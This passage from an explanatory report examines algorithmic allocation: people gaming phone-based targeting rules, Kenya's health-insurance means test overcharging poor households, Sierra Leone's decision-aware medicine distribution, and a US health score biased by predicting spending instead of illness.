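These figures come from a fairly easy test. The rules used at most three habits each, and the most anyone could win in a week was about $10. Ordinary phone habits also explained less than 3% of the differences in income, so the rules had little accuracy to lose. For income alone, the difference between the two open rules could be due to chance. The evidence that the robust rule is better comes from pooling all the traits, some of which, such as how many texts people normally send, were much easier to predict and to fake.

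Novissi's model used hundreds of figures, and estimating how easily people could change each one would take a much bigger experiment. Asking people to guess is cheaper but less reliable. When the researchers had 171 people predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experiment's measurements of how hard the figures were to change.

Secrecy has drawbacks that don't appear in the table. People whom Novissi turned down couldn't check their scores for errors if they didn't know what went into them. European Union law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, which would make a fully secret rule hard to defend there. Secrecy also doesn't stop people from trying to game the rule. Participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners seem, if anything, to have made fewer calls and sent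 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although the estimates are imprecise.

People can also discover a secret rule, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model on their new behaviour. Retraining can fail too, as it did in a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show the danger. The retrained model stopped rewarding a habit because people were faking it. People then returned to their normal behaviour, so the next version rewarded the habit again. The rule was still alternating after 1,000 rounds.

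Gaming might occasionally help the programme reach poor people, if they have more time to spend on it than rich people do. The Kenyan results give little reason to count on this, since people who described themselves as good with technology found gaming about 9% easier, and they are unlikely to be the poorest.

A poverty programme would also reward different behaviour from the Kenyan app, which mostly paid people to use their phones more. To look poor, people might have to call their relatives less or stop keeping money on their phones. The robust rule's objective, as tested, includes only errors in the payments, not these sacrifices. In their 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues show how to add the burden of gaming the rule to the objective, but the planner would have to decide how much to value a phone call someone didn't make.

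## Kenya: health insurance premiums set by predicted income

Since October 2024, Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) has charged households without a salary 2.75% of their predicted income. It predicts that income from 43 facts about the household, such as what its roof is made of and whether it owns a radio. Journalists who rebuilt the formula found that it overestimated the incomes of 80% of the poorest households. Such errors can make poor people pay too much, whereas errors in Togo's program, which predicted who was poor in order to give them money, left some poor people without aid. The statistical method inevitably produces some errors of this kind, but officials chose how to use it, and they went ahead after consultants had warned them that it would overcharge the poor.

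### Charging people whose income nobody records

About 83% of Kenyan workers are in the informal economy and have no reliable income records, according to The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026). The public insurer, the National Health Insurance Fund (NHIF), let them join for a flat 500 Kenyan shillings (KSh) a month, a little under $4. The fund fell deeply into debt, and in 2023 Parliament passed a law to replace it with the Social Health Authority (SHA). The law would require everyone to register and people who earned more to pay more.

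*The Social Health Insurance Regulations, 2024* (Kenya Gazette, 2024) require employers to deduct 2.75% of their workers' gross pay each month. Other households owe 2.75% of the income that SHA's "means testing instrument" predicts for them, payable a year at a time. The minimum is KSh300 a month, or about $2.30. SHA uses the same test to find households too poor to pay, whose premiums the national or county government is supposed to cover. If the test overestimates a poor household's income, the household can lose that help and face a higher premium.

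People only need to register to use dispensaries and health centres, and the rules entitle everyone to emergency treatment. The premium mainly pays for other hospital care.

### From a survey to a premium

The World Bank economist Margaret Grosh helped formalise the proxy means test in the mid-1990s, according to the methodology the newsroom Lighthouse Reports published with its investigation of SHA. Egypt, Indonesia and Rwanda are among the countries that have since used one. Governments mostly use these tests to decide who qualifies for help, which only requires ranking households roughly from poorest to richest. Kenya also needs accurate income predictions because it uses them to set premiums, so any error changes what a household owes.

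SHA built its formula from a 2021 survey of 17,000 households. The survey recorded how people lived and what they owned in enough detail for statisticians to estimate each household's consumption per person. Economists often prefer consumption to income because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings.

A linear regression then links consumption to the 43 facts:

log(consumption per person) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₃*x*₄₃

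Each *x* is a fact about the household, such as 1 if it owns a radio and 0 if it doesn't, and each *b* is the weight on that fact. The weights are set to minimize the sum of squared errors across all the surveyed households. Using the logarithm stops a few very rich households from dominating the result. It also makes each fact change the prediction by a percentage, so with a weight of 0.1, owning a radio would raise the prediction by about 10.5%. Urban and rural areas have separate weights because an extra room, for example, may be a stronger sign of wealth in a city.

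When a household registers, the system multiplies each answer by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total back into shillings. Officials and journalists call this AI, although it is linear regression, which is about the simplest kind of machine learning.

Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) works through an example, a family of four who grow maize in rural Murang'a County and have had a bad harvest. These are some of the larger adjustments to their predicted monthly income:

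| Fact about the household | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Owns its home | +KSh3,287 |
| Owns a phone | +KSh2,970 |
| Has electricity | +KSh2,139 |
| Education | +KSh1,667 |
| Owns a radio | +KSh1,234 |
| Iron roof | −KSh1,710 |
| Concrete floor | −KSh2,338 |

The family's actual income is KSh11,000 a month, but the prediction is KSh18,500, so they owe about KSh509 instead of KSh303. A concrete floor lowers the prediction, which seems odd but can happen when facts overlap. A house with a concrete floor often has electricity too, and the regression is fitted only to make the total accurate. The bad harvest doesn't affect the prediction.

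### Rebuilding the formula

The government published the general form of the equation in March 2024, but not the facts that went into it. Africa Uncensored asked SHA for the details in August 2025 and got no answer until the Ombudsman ordered the agency to respond. That November SHA identified the survey and the 43 facts but didn't disclose the weights, so Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian obtained the survey and estimated the weights themselves. They used 80% of the households for the estimate and the rest to test the predictions. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

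The reconstructed formula explained 66% of the variance in log consumption among urban households and 46% among rural ones, in line with similar tests elsewhere. It overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and was about right for 16%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest households.

The formula missed 39% of the poorest 40% of households and more than half of the poorest quarter. Choosing households at random would miss 60% and 75%, respectively, so the formula is better than chance at identifying the poor. It may also be better than most such tests, since Lighthouse Reports cites a study of four other countries in which they missed between 44% and 71% of poor households.

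The formula was more likely to miss poor households that had something associated with wealth, such as a metal roof like Rosa's, electricity, a secondary education or an address in a richer county. One elderly farmer and his wife told the surveyors that they sometimes skipped meals. They also had a covered toilet, a radio and a year of vocational school between them, and the formula would charge them more than 2.5 times what they should pay.

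The journalists couldn't check their weights against SHA's, and the agency may have cleaned the data or adjusted the predictions in ways it didn't disclose. They also tested the formula on survey answers, but real applicants' answers affect their premiums, which gives them a reason to misreport. SHA says it tries to prevent this by filling in the answers from government databases.

An earlier study offers some support for the reconstruction. In *Social protection in Kenya*, Ng'ang'a and Khaoya (2025) built a means test from the same survey, and it explained a similar share of the variance. But they reported a much lower exclusion error for the poorest 40%, at 25.9%. They withdrew the study in May 2026, the month the investigation came out, so neither figure is strong evidence.

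### Why the predictions lean towards the average

A regression overestimates the incomes of poor households and underestimates those of rich ones even when nobody has made a mistake. The 43 facts account for less than half of the variation in income between rural households. If a family is very poor, those facts usually reflect only part of its poverty. They may miss the effect of a lost job or an illness, so the predicted income is too high.

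The size of the effect depends on the share of variance in log consumption that the formula explains, which is 0.46 for rural households and 0.66 for urban ones. If a rural household's log consumption is *z* standard deviations below the average, the formula will on average place it only 0.46*z* below. (The standard deviation measures how spread out households are, and in a bell-shaped distribution about one in 40 is more than two standard deviations below the average.) The formula therefore places a household that is two standard deviations below the average only 0.92 below, a gap of 1.08. If one standard deviation is 0.6 in logarithms, the gap is 0.65, and the household owes about *e*^0.65, or 1.9, times what it should. An urban household in the same position would owe about 1.5 times what it should.

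Suppose the average rural household has KSh40,000 a month, which is an invented figure:

| Household | True income | Average prediction | Correct premium | Premium charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below average | KSh12,000 | KSh23,000 | KSh331 | KSh633 |
| Average | KSh40,000 | KSh40,000 | KSh1,100 | KSh1,100 |
| Two standard deviations above average | KSh133,000 | KSh69,000 | KSh3,652 | KSh1,910 |

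The rich household gains far more shillings than the poor one loses, but the poor household is much more likely to notice. For the poorest households, the minimum premium matters more than the prediction. The minimum of KSh300 is 2.75% of about KSh10,900, so a household living on KSh6,000 owes 5% of its income even if the formula predicts that income exactly.

If the 43 facts were no help in predicting income, the regression would predict the average for everybody, and every household would owe a flat fee like the NHIF's. With perfect predictions, each household would owe exactly 2.75% of its income. The rural formula is about halfway between the two, so a household with ten times the income of another owes, on average, only about three times as much.

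A designer could undo the effect by dividing each prediction's distance from the average by 0.46. Very poor households would then owe the right amount on average. But this would also magnify every other error. A typical rural prediction would be wrong by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 1.6, and some families with ordinary incomes would be charged premiums meant for rich ones.

The unstretched formula is also fair in one sense, because it is roughly right on average for households that give the same answers. No formula can be right on average both for households with the same answers and for households with the same income, unless it predicts every household's income perfectly. A more powerful model would help only if the answers contain information that the regression misses. Otherwise SHA would need to ask different questions, or ask more often.

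### Which mistake to prefer

David Khaoya, one of the two researchers who withdrew their study, also worked on SHA's early design as a health economist at the consultancy Palladium. He told the journalists that the designers knew they would have to choose between classifying poor households correctly, which would let some rich ones pay too little, and classifying rich households correctly, which would charge some poor ones too much. By his account, the government preferred the second option. He argued that a rich person with a low premium will never ask to pay more, while a poor person with a high premium can appeal.

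He is surely right about who would complain, but his argument depends on appeals working. According to Lighthouse Reports, Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi, struggled to pay her premium while pregnant and used SHA's automated appeal line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason. One case can't show how often appeals fail. Still, it is hard to contest a prediction when the weights are secret, and someone who needs an operation may not have time to appeal.

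It isn't clear how the government's preference got into the formula, if it did. An ordinary regression penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, and the reconstructed formula also gets most of the wealthiest households wrong. The government may have made adjustments that SHA hasn't disclosed, or decided not to correct the overcharging.

Correcting it would have reduced SHA's revenue. The researchers who costed the plan to end extreme poverty trained their networks with a much larger penalty for overestimating what a household lives on, and SHA could do something similar. If overestimates counted three times as heavily as underestimates, the rural predictions in the example above would all fall by about 26%. The poorest household in the table would owe 1.4 times the correct amount instead of 1.9 times. Ignoring the minimum premium, SHA would also collect about 26% less from rural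 households, and most of that reduction would go to better-off households.

The government seems to have wanted higher premiums instead. An engineer who worked on the model told The Elephant that, after the revenue estimates came in, officials asked for a way to "make this have a higher yield so that people contribute more." This is one anonymous account, and it doesn't establish that anyone changed the formula. But a change would have been easy to make, and nobody outside SHA could have detected it. Adding 0.1 to *a* in the equation raises every premium above the minimum by 10.5%.

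### The warning before the launch

Under the rules, people were to start paying in July 2024. That month, a Senate committee reported that SHA had not yet done any means testing or bought the digital platform for it. The launch was postponed to October.

Meanwhile, the consultancy IDinsight had spent months examining the model for SHA. In its report, IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households." The 2021 survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and Kenyans had since been through several economic shocks. The consultants wrote that without new data, SHA was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people could pay. One source told the journalists that the International Labour Organization and the World Bank had also cautioned that the test would not handle irregular earnings well.

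No new national survey was available, so IDinsight proposed changes to the model and a way for people to contest their premiums. Its version would first sort households into low, middle and high incomes, then place them in narrower bands. Some fixed rules would override the result. For example, a household whose head was out of work would go into the band from KSh5,000 to KSh10,000. IDinsight expected predictions for low-income households to improve by 7%, but said it couldn't guarantee that the model as a whole would improve.

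When the journalists tested IDinsight's version on the 2021 survey, it put 47% of households in the right band, compared with 54% for the simple regression, and it overcharged more of the poor. The test may be a little unfair to IDinsight, which had collected newer data of its own because the old survey was out of date. IDinsight told The Elephant that improving the model's overall performance was outside its contract.

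The consultants delivered their code in the last days of September 2024, just before the launch. When SHA answered the information request more than a year later, it described the original regression, so it may never have used the consultants' code.

### The case for a formula

SHA replied to the investigation on 6 May 2026. Its main argument, according to People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026), is that the old system was worse. The NHIF took KSh500 from someone earning KSh10,000 (5%) and KSh1,700 from someone earning KSh1 million (0.17%). The argument is strong because even a formula that goes only halfway from a flat fee to a true percentage is fairer than a flat fee, as long as the average premium doesn't rise.

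SHA also said that 92% of the informal households it had assessed owed KSh850 a month or less, with 45% owing between KSh300 and KSh500. The other 55% therefore owe more than the KSh500 that the NHIF charged. These figures don't show whether the right households got the low premiums. Predictions that lean towards the average would also produce this narrow range, although many of these households probably do have similar incomes.

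SHA also defended the tool by saying that large errors were unlikely because universities, research institutions and development partners had helped develop it. But a regression would still overestimate the incomes of the poor, however skilled the statisticians who fitted it.

A better argument for the formula is what happened when Kenya relied on people's judgement. In 2020 and 2021 the government offered free insurance to poor households and left much of the selection to the counties, where health volunteers and village elders drew up lists on paper. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?*, a 2025 policy brief from a Kenyan research programme, found that local politicians sometimes used the lists to reward supporters. The scheme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48% registered their fingerprints or other biometrics, and many never learned that they were enrolled.

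An earlier subsidy relied on a list from the ministry in charge of social protection. About 65% of the people it covered came from the wealthiest groups, according to Maritim and colleagues' *Poverty Is a Social Issue, Not a Mathematical Problem* (2026). A formula that misses 39% of the poorest households looks much better by comparison. But the officials and health workers Maritim and colleagues interviewed also worried about SHA's test. They expected it to leave out people whose neighbours would recognise them as poor, and they thought people would manipulate it.

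The brief recommends using an electronic means test and having communities check the results. The checks would catch some of the families whose roof or radio makes them look less poor than they are, but would also let local politics influence the results again. They would be easier to use for deciding who gets free insurance than for setting premiums, because neighbours may know that a family is struggling without knowing whether it can afford KSh300 or KSh650.

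Kenya could also pay for everyone's care out of taxes and stop predicting incomes. The journalists measured the formula's errors but didn't compare it with this or any other alternative, so their results don't show whether Kenya has a better option.

### Registered but not paying

On 18 November 2026 President William Ruto told Parliament that 33.7 million Kenyans had registered with SHA, compared with about 8 million under the NHIF in 2022. allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), a guide by the fact-checkers Africa Check, found no support for the 8 million figure. According to official records, the NHIF had about 30 million members in June 2022, including dependants, though the two schemes count people somewhat differently.

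At the end of March 2026 SHA had 16.8 million principal members but only 4.78 million active contributors. Of the members, 12.6 million were in the informal sector and 4.2 million were salaried. Employers deduct premiums from salaries, so nearly all the salaried members may have been paying. If they were, only about 600,000 informal members were paying, or about one in 20. The number of contributors had barely changed by August, when Kahenda reported the latest figures in *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums*.

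Bad predictions can't be the only reason people don't pay. Some healthy people would skip even a correct premium, and hospitals complain that SHA hasn't reimbursed them, which gives people another reason to doubt that paying is worthwhile. Having to pay for a whole year also makes any premium harder to afford.

Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi and has four children, stayed out of SHA until she fell and badly broke her leg. At the hospital she learned that her premium was KSh650 a month, which implies a predicted income of about KSh23,600, and that she had to pay for the whole year, KSh7,800. Even the minimum premium would have come to KSh3,600 for the year. Her friends raised less than half of the KSh7,800. The hospital sent her home, and she had her operation a week later.

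The insurance can be worth a great deal to people who do pay. Ruto told Parliament that SHA covered the full KSh966,000 cost of a kidney transplant for a small-scale farmer whose premium was KSh840 a month.

SHA doesn't appear to have changed its formula since the investigation. In late November 2026, Africa Check described the same questionnaire, 2.75% rate and minimum. But SHA has never published the formula's weights, so it could have adjusted them without telling anyone. allAfrica's *How SHA Works* (2026), an account of the health ministry's explainer from 30 November, still lists support from higher earners as a principle of the scheme. That support shrinks whenever the formula underestimates their income.

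In July Ruto announced plans to drop means testing for university funding, and Senator Boni Khalwale urged him to scrap SHA for the same reasons, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). The government has instead sent SHA teams door to door until 15 December to register people and get them to pay. The teams can offer flexible payment arrangements, as allAfrica's *SHA Commences Door-to-Door Nationwide Registration and Compliance Drive* (2026) reports. These could spare someone like Nduta from paying a year's premium at once, but she would still owe KSh650 a month.

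## Sierra Leone: distributing scarce medicines to clinics

Sierra Leone predicts how much medicine each clinic will need so that it can divide a limited free supply among them, whereas Kenya predicts what households earn in order to charge them. Sierra Leone's system costs about $30 a month to run, and in a 2023 trial it raised patients' use of the products it allocated by an estimated 19%. It probably did better than the spreadsheet it replaced, but the trial can't show how much of the gain came from machine learning.

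### Full shelves and empty shelves

Since 2010 Sierra Leone has offered free care to pregnant women, breastfeeding mothers and children under five. Its maternal death rate, 717 per 100,000 births, is among the highest in the world. Foreign donors provide most of the free medicines, and the National Medical Supplies Agency sends them every three months to more than 1,000 hospitals and clinics.

*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that University of Pennsylvania researchers built with the agency. Agency officials estimated that about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled. There often wasn't enough medicine, but some clinics also ran out while others had more than they needed. In Tonkolili district in early 2022, 22% of the clinics with stock had a surplus, and much of what clinics didn't use expired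 or went to waste.

The agency's spreadsheet estimated each clinic's needs from its average use over the previous three months, so it couldn't anticipate seasonal diseases such as malaria. Officials were often short of time and entered old figures, and district pharmacists changed many of the results by hand. An earlier project, inspired by Coca-Cola's supply chain, had tried to restock facilities more often, but after five years it had reached only about 8% of them. The new system kept the same trucks and timetable and changed only the quantities delivered.

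### Dividing the stock

For each product, the agency has *b* units to give out. Clinic *n* already has *sₙ* units, will need *dₙ* and receives *aₙ*. The system chooses the allocation that

minimises E[Σ max(*dₙ* − *sₙ* − *aₙ*, 0)], subject to Σ*aₙ* ≤ *b* and *aₙ* ≥ 0.

The sum is the unmet demand, the number of units that patients need and can't get. E is the average over possible quarters, because nobody knows *dₙ* in advance. The objective has the same form as the poverty gap, so the next box goes to whichever clinic is most likely to run short.

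Minimising the number of clinics that run out would have the same flaw as minimising the poverty rate. Suppose a hospital needs 300 vials, three clinics need 100 each, and the agency has only 300. The agency could keep three of the four facilities stocked by sending the hospital nothing.

The system also allocates one product at a time, so it never has to rank oxytocin, which controls bleeding after childbirth, against rehydration salts for children with diarrhoea.

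### Forecasting from poor records

Clinics have reported their monthly use of each product to a national database since 2020. For the first allocation, the researchers had at most 37 monthly figures per product and clinic, and many were missing or unreliable. The records also show only what a clinic handed out, which is less than patients needed in months when the clinic ran out, so the researchers dropped those months from the training data.

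To make up for the short records, the researchers trained one model on all the medicines and clinics together, and another on supplies such as gloves and syringes. Both are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. If well-documented rural clinics use more of a medicine in the rainy season, the model can predict the same for a clinic with patchy records. Combining data in this way is called multi-task learning.

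Pooling the data could also put poor areas at a disadvantage. Understaffed clinics keep worse records, so the model learns mostly from better-off places, where demand may follow a different pattern. As a safeguard, the researchers made a second estimate of each clinic's demand that doesn't depend on its own records:

demand = *C* × *r* × *pₙ*

Here *pₙ* is the number of people the clinic serves, *r* is the share who are women and children, and *C* is the product's average use per eligible person. The researchers worked out *pₙ* from population maps, travel times and satellite images of vegetation, which can indicate human activity.

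The researchers then added these population-based estimates to the training data as if they were observations, a technique called a catalytic prior. The fewer records a clinic has, the more the estimate influences its forecast. This method would underestimate demand in a place with unusually high rates of disease, but it avoids treating missing records as a lack of patients.

### When the more accurate forecast does worse

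Suppose the agency has 160 packs of rehydration salts for a hospital and two clinics, and two forecasts to choose from:

| | Hospital | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packs already in stock | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Packs patients will need | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| First forecast | 300 | 80 | 80 |
| Second forecast | 400 | 100 | 60 |

The first forecast is off by 40 packs in total and the second by 100. But an agency that used the first would send 80 packs to each clinic, leaving A 20 short and B with 20 to spare. If it used the second, it would send both clinics exactly what they need. The second forecast's error about the hospital does no harm, because the hospital has enough either way.

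Decision-aware learning trains a model to avoid the errors that would do the most harm to the allocation. The researchers first train an ordinary model and use it to work out a trial allocation. They then train the model again to minimise

Σ *wₙ*(forecast − actual)²,

where the weight *wₙ* is larger for clinics likely to run short under the trial allocation. If the hospital's weight were zero, the first forecast would score 800 and the second 0. The real system gives well-stocked clinics a smaller weight instead of ignoring them.

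The weights are needed only because the model can't forecast every clinic perfectly. *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a straight line fitted to rich and poor clinics whose demand follows different patterns. The line falls between the two groups and is wrong about both, however much data there is. Weighting moves it towards the poor clinics, where accuracy matters, but makes the forecasts less suitable for other purposes, such as deciding how much to buy for the hospital next year.

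Before the trial, the researchers tested several methods on past records. These figures, calculated from the rounded reductions they report, show how much demand each method would have left unmet if the spreadsheet's figure is set at 100:

| Method | Unmet demand |
|---|---|
| Existing spreadsheet | 100 |
| Three-month average, with the new way of dividing stock | 17 |
| Separate forecast for each clinic and product | 11 |
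| Stock divided by population | 3 |
| New system without the weights | 2.1 |
| New system | 2 |

The weights reduced unmet demand by only 5%. Using census data to divide the stock in proportion to the number of women and children in each area would have removed about 97% of the unmet demand left by the spreadsheet. The test treats recorded use as true demand, so the real differences may be smaller. But the trial compared the new system only with the spreadsheet, and a simple population rule might have done nearly as well.

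### The trial in five districts

In June 2023 the government introduced the system in five randomly chosen districts out of the country's 16. The other 11 got their stock by the usual method, and the system divided what was left among clinics in the five chosen districts. The government adopted the system nationwide the following quarter.

Officials could change any of the system's figures, for example if the data were out of date or they wanted to keep a larger reserve, but they rarely changed much. Officials in Tonkolili followed the recommendations exactly, and even in the district that departed from them most, the average difference was about 11%. Some officials had feared that the tool would take their jobs or that they would be blamed for its mistakes, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Transforming Health Care Logistics With Low-Cost AI*. Chung spent weeks training them and led the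 design of an interface that looked much like their old spreadsheet.

The researchers estimated the effect with a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. They weighted the 746 clinics in the other districts so that, before the trial, the group's use of the products followed the same trend as use in the 312 pilot clinics. Any later difference in trend is the estimated effect. For example, if use rose from 100 to 125 in the pilot clinics and from 100 to 105 in the weighted group, the estimated effect would be an increase of 20, or 19% of the 105 expected without the system.

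The actual estimate was also 19%, with a margin of error from about 4% to 34%. Among clinics within 15 kilometres of a border between a pilot and a non-pilot district, the estimate was 21%. Another check compared the system's 36 products with others that the agency allocated differently, and found an 18% rise. It included the national rollout, when no district was left for comparison.

There are several reasons to be less sure of the size of the effect than these similar figures suggest:

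- The government assigned whole districts, but the margin of error treats clinics as separate cases. A disease outbreak in one or two of the five districts could have raised demand at many clinics at once.
- The pilot districts received whatever stock remained after the others had theirs. If that was a generous amount, use would have risen under any method, and the main comparison doesn't adjust for it.
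- For 20 of the 36 products, the comparison districts had no usable record of consumption more than half the time. Using only products with similar gaps in both groups still gives a rise of 18%.
- The researchers measured the effect in standard deviations, then converted it to a percentage. A rise of 0.116 became 19% in the main analysis, while 0.115 became 37% in a separate analysis of how closely districts followed the recommendations.

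### Which clinics gained

Knowledge at Wharton reports a 32% rise at clinics serving "poorer, more remote populations." In the study, the 32% rise was at clinics that had run out of a product at least once since 2020, about three quarters of all the clinics. The rise at rural clinics was 16% or 19%, depending on the definition of rural.

Large facilities gained the most, at 36%, while the 10% rise at small ones could be due to chance. The agency wanted to give large facilities priority, and the researchers came to understand why. According to *Behind the Paper*, a team member's account, they were unsure whether to favour rural clinics until field visits showed that small ones were often unreliable or closed, so patients went to larger facilities in emergencies.

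This makes sense for patients who can travel, but it does little for a woman in labour who can't. A clinic that is often closed or empty will also record few patients, so its measured demand will be lower than the area's need. The population estimate corrects some of this, but more medicine won't help if nobody is there to give it out.

### From medicines to health

Clinics don't record the patients they turn away, so the researchers couldn't observe unmet demand and measured consumption instead. If total demand is fixed and clinics don't waste anything, each extra unit that patients receive reduces unmet demand by one unit. The researchers looked for signs that well-stocked clinics hand out medicine too freely and found none, though they had only monthly totals.

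Consumption is still a proxy for health, and the study didn't measure illness or deaths. A tablet counts the same whether it saves a child's life or goes to someone with the wrong diagnosis. Some medicines recorded as consumed may not have reached patients. Sesay reports in *NMSA Cracks Down on Drug Misuse While Expanding Free Healthcare Access* that the agency's head, Jatu Abdulai, who is also one of the study's authors, has publicly warned against selling the free supplies. If someone sells a box and records it as dispensed, the stock records still match, so the model would count the box as demand and might send more.

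Chung and colleagues put the cost of averting one DALY at $5.24, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the health gained. Their formula adds up the benefit of one extra unit of each product without multiplying by the number of units. The only cost it includes is $360 a year for the server, not the researchers' time, the training or the record-keeping that the forecasts depend on.

### When there is too little to divide

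Better allocation helps most when the total stock is close to what clinics need, which Chung and colleagues found was often the case. In the example with the hospital and two clinics, 160 packs were enough for everyone if the agency sent them to the right places. With only 40 packs, the agency would leave 120 packs of need unmet under either forecast or any other split between the two clinics. It would then have to decide which patients come first, and an objective that counts only unmet units gives no basis for that decision.

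A shortage on that scale occurred at the end of 2023, a few months after the national rollout, when donors had sent so little that the agency skipped a distribution. A new consignment arrived in November 2026, but clinics still face shortages, and the programme needs about $48.7 million a year, according to *Health Minister Unveils New Free Health Care Medicines for Mothers and Children* (Kamuskay, 2026). The government has little room to replace lost aid, since salaries take 75% of its 2026 health budget, by UNICEF's count. *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone* (Concern Worldwide, 2026) describes how bad roads and heavy rain also delay deliveries to remote clinics, a problem that better allocation doesn't solve.

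### The case for a narrow tool

The setting was unusually favourable for the system. By law, one agency buys, stores and distributes medicines for all public institutions, according to WHO's *The National Medical Supplies Agency Act*, so the researchers needed only that agency to act on their figures. AI Village's agents, by contrast, had no standing with anyone who could enrol people for benefits.

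The agency also gets new data every month and retrains the model before each allocation, while Kenya's premiums still depend on a 2021 survey. If a clinic gets too few rehydration salts in June, the agency can send more in September. That may be too late for a child who needed them in July, but it keeps one bad forecast from doing harm for years.

The narrow goal also limits the damage the system can do. It can send a box to the wrong clinic, but it can't charge a patient, close a hospital or take medicine that a clinic already has. Its objective leaves out a great deal, including how ill patients are and how far they must travel, but officials who know about those things can still change its recommendations. They may do so less often as they get used to accepting them.

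Other countries could probably adapt the software, since 53 of Africa's 54 countries use the same health database. Using it to divide medicines between countries would be much harder. Sierra Leone's agency can send less to one district and more to another, but no agency has the authority to do the same between countries.

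## United States and United Kingdom: scoring patients for care and for liver transplants

Some health systems in the United States and the United Kingdom score and rank individual patients, whereas Sierra Leone's system works out how many packs each clinic needs. A widely used US score was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its designers trained it to predict medical spending. It therefore missed many Black patients, because less was spent on them than on equally sick White patients. The UK's score for allocating livers estimates how much longer each patient would live with a transplant. That is a sensible thing to measure, but the score counts only the next five years, and younger patients would gain most of their extra years after that.

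### A health score that predicted spending

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use scoring tools to choose who gets in. The industry estimates that these tools are used on about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one of these scores at a large academic hospital. They compared it with the medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

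The score used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's medical costs, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

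Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport, child care or time off work. Distrust and discrimination may also keep people from getting care. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if some were getting treatment late.

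Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist regularly and has medical costs of $9,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work and has costs of $6,000. An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would rank the first person higher, although the second may need the extra nurse more. Better predictions therefore wouldn't remove the bias. The designers had left race out of the inputs, but that didn't remove it either, because the spending records already reflected the difference in access.

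To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Changing what the score predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. These are the results for the 3% of patients each model ranked highest:

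| Prediction target | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring patients. A health system that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would do slightly worse with the illness score.

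The new target is still a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor are less likely to have their conditions diagnosed, so a count of conditions may also understate their needs. Using the count assumes that the programme would help the sickest patients most, which the study didn't test.

Doctors had the final say over enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

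The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. The researchers then began working unpaid with the company on a version it could release.

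Since then, much of the reform in US medicine has concerned inputs. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes medical societies removing race from their formulas, including a 2023 decision by an American Thoracic Society panel on diagnosing lung disease. Removing race would not have fixed the cost score, which never used it. In 2024 the federal government issued a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients' care. From May 2025, hospitals and insurers that take federal health money also had to look for tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and try to reduce any risk of discrimination. The cost score used age and sex, so a search might have found it, but someone would still have had to compare its results with patients' health to see the bias. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there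 is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models for bias.

### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, began offering livers from brain-dead donors nationally instead of by region. When such a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible patient. The score uses 16 facts about the patient, including age and several blood tests, and six about the donor (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, 2025). The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

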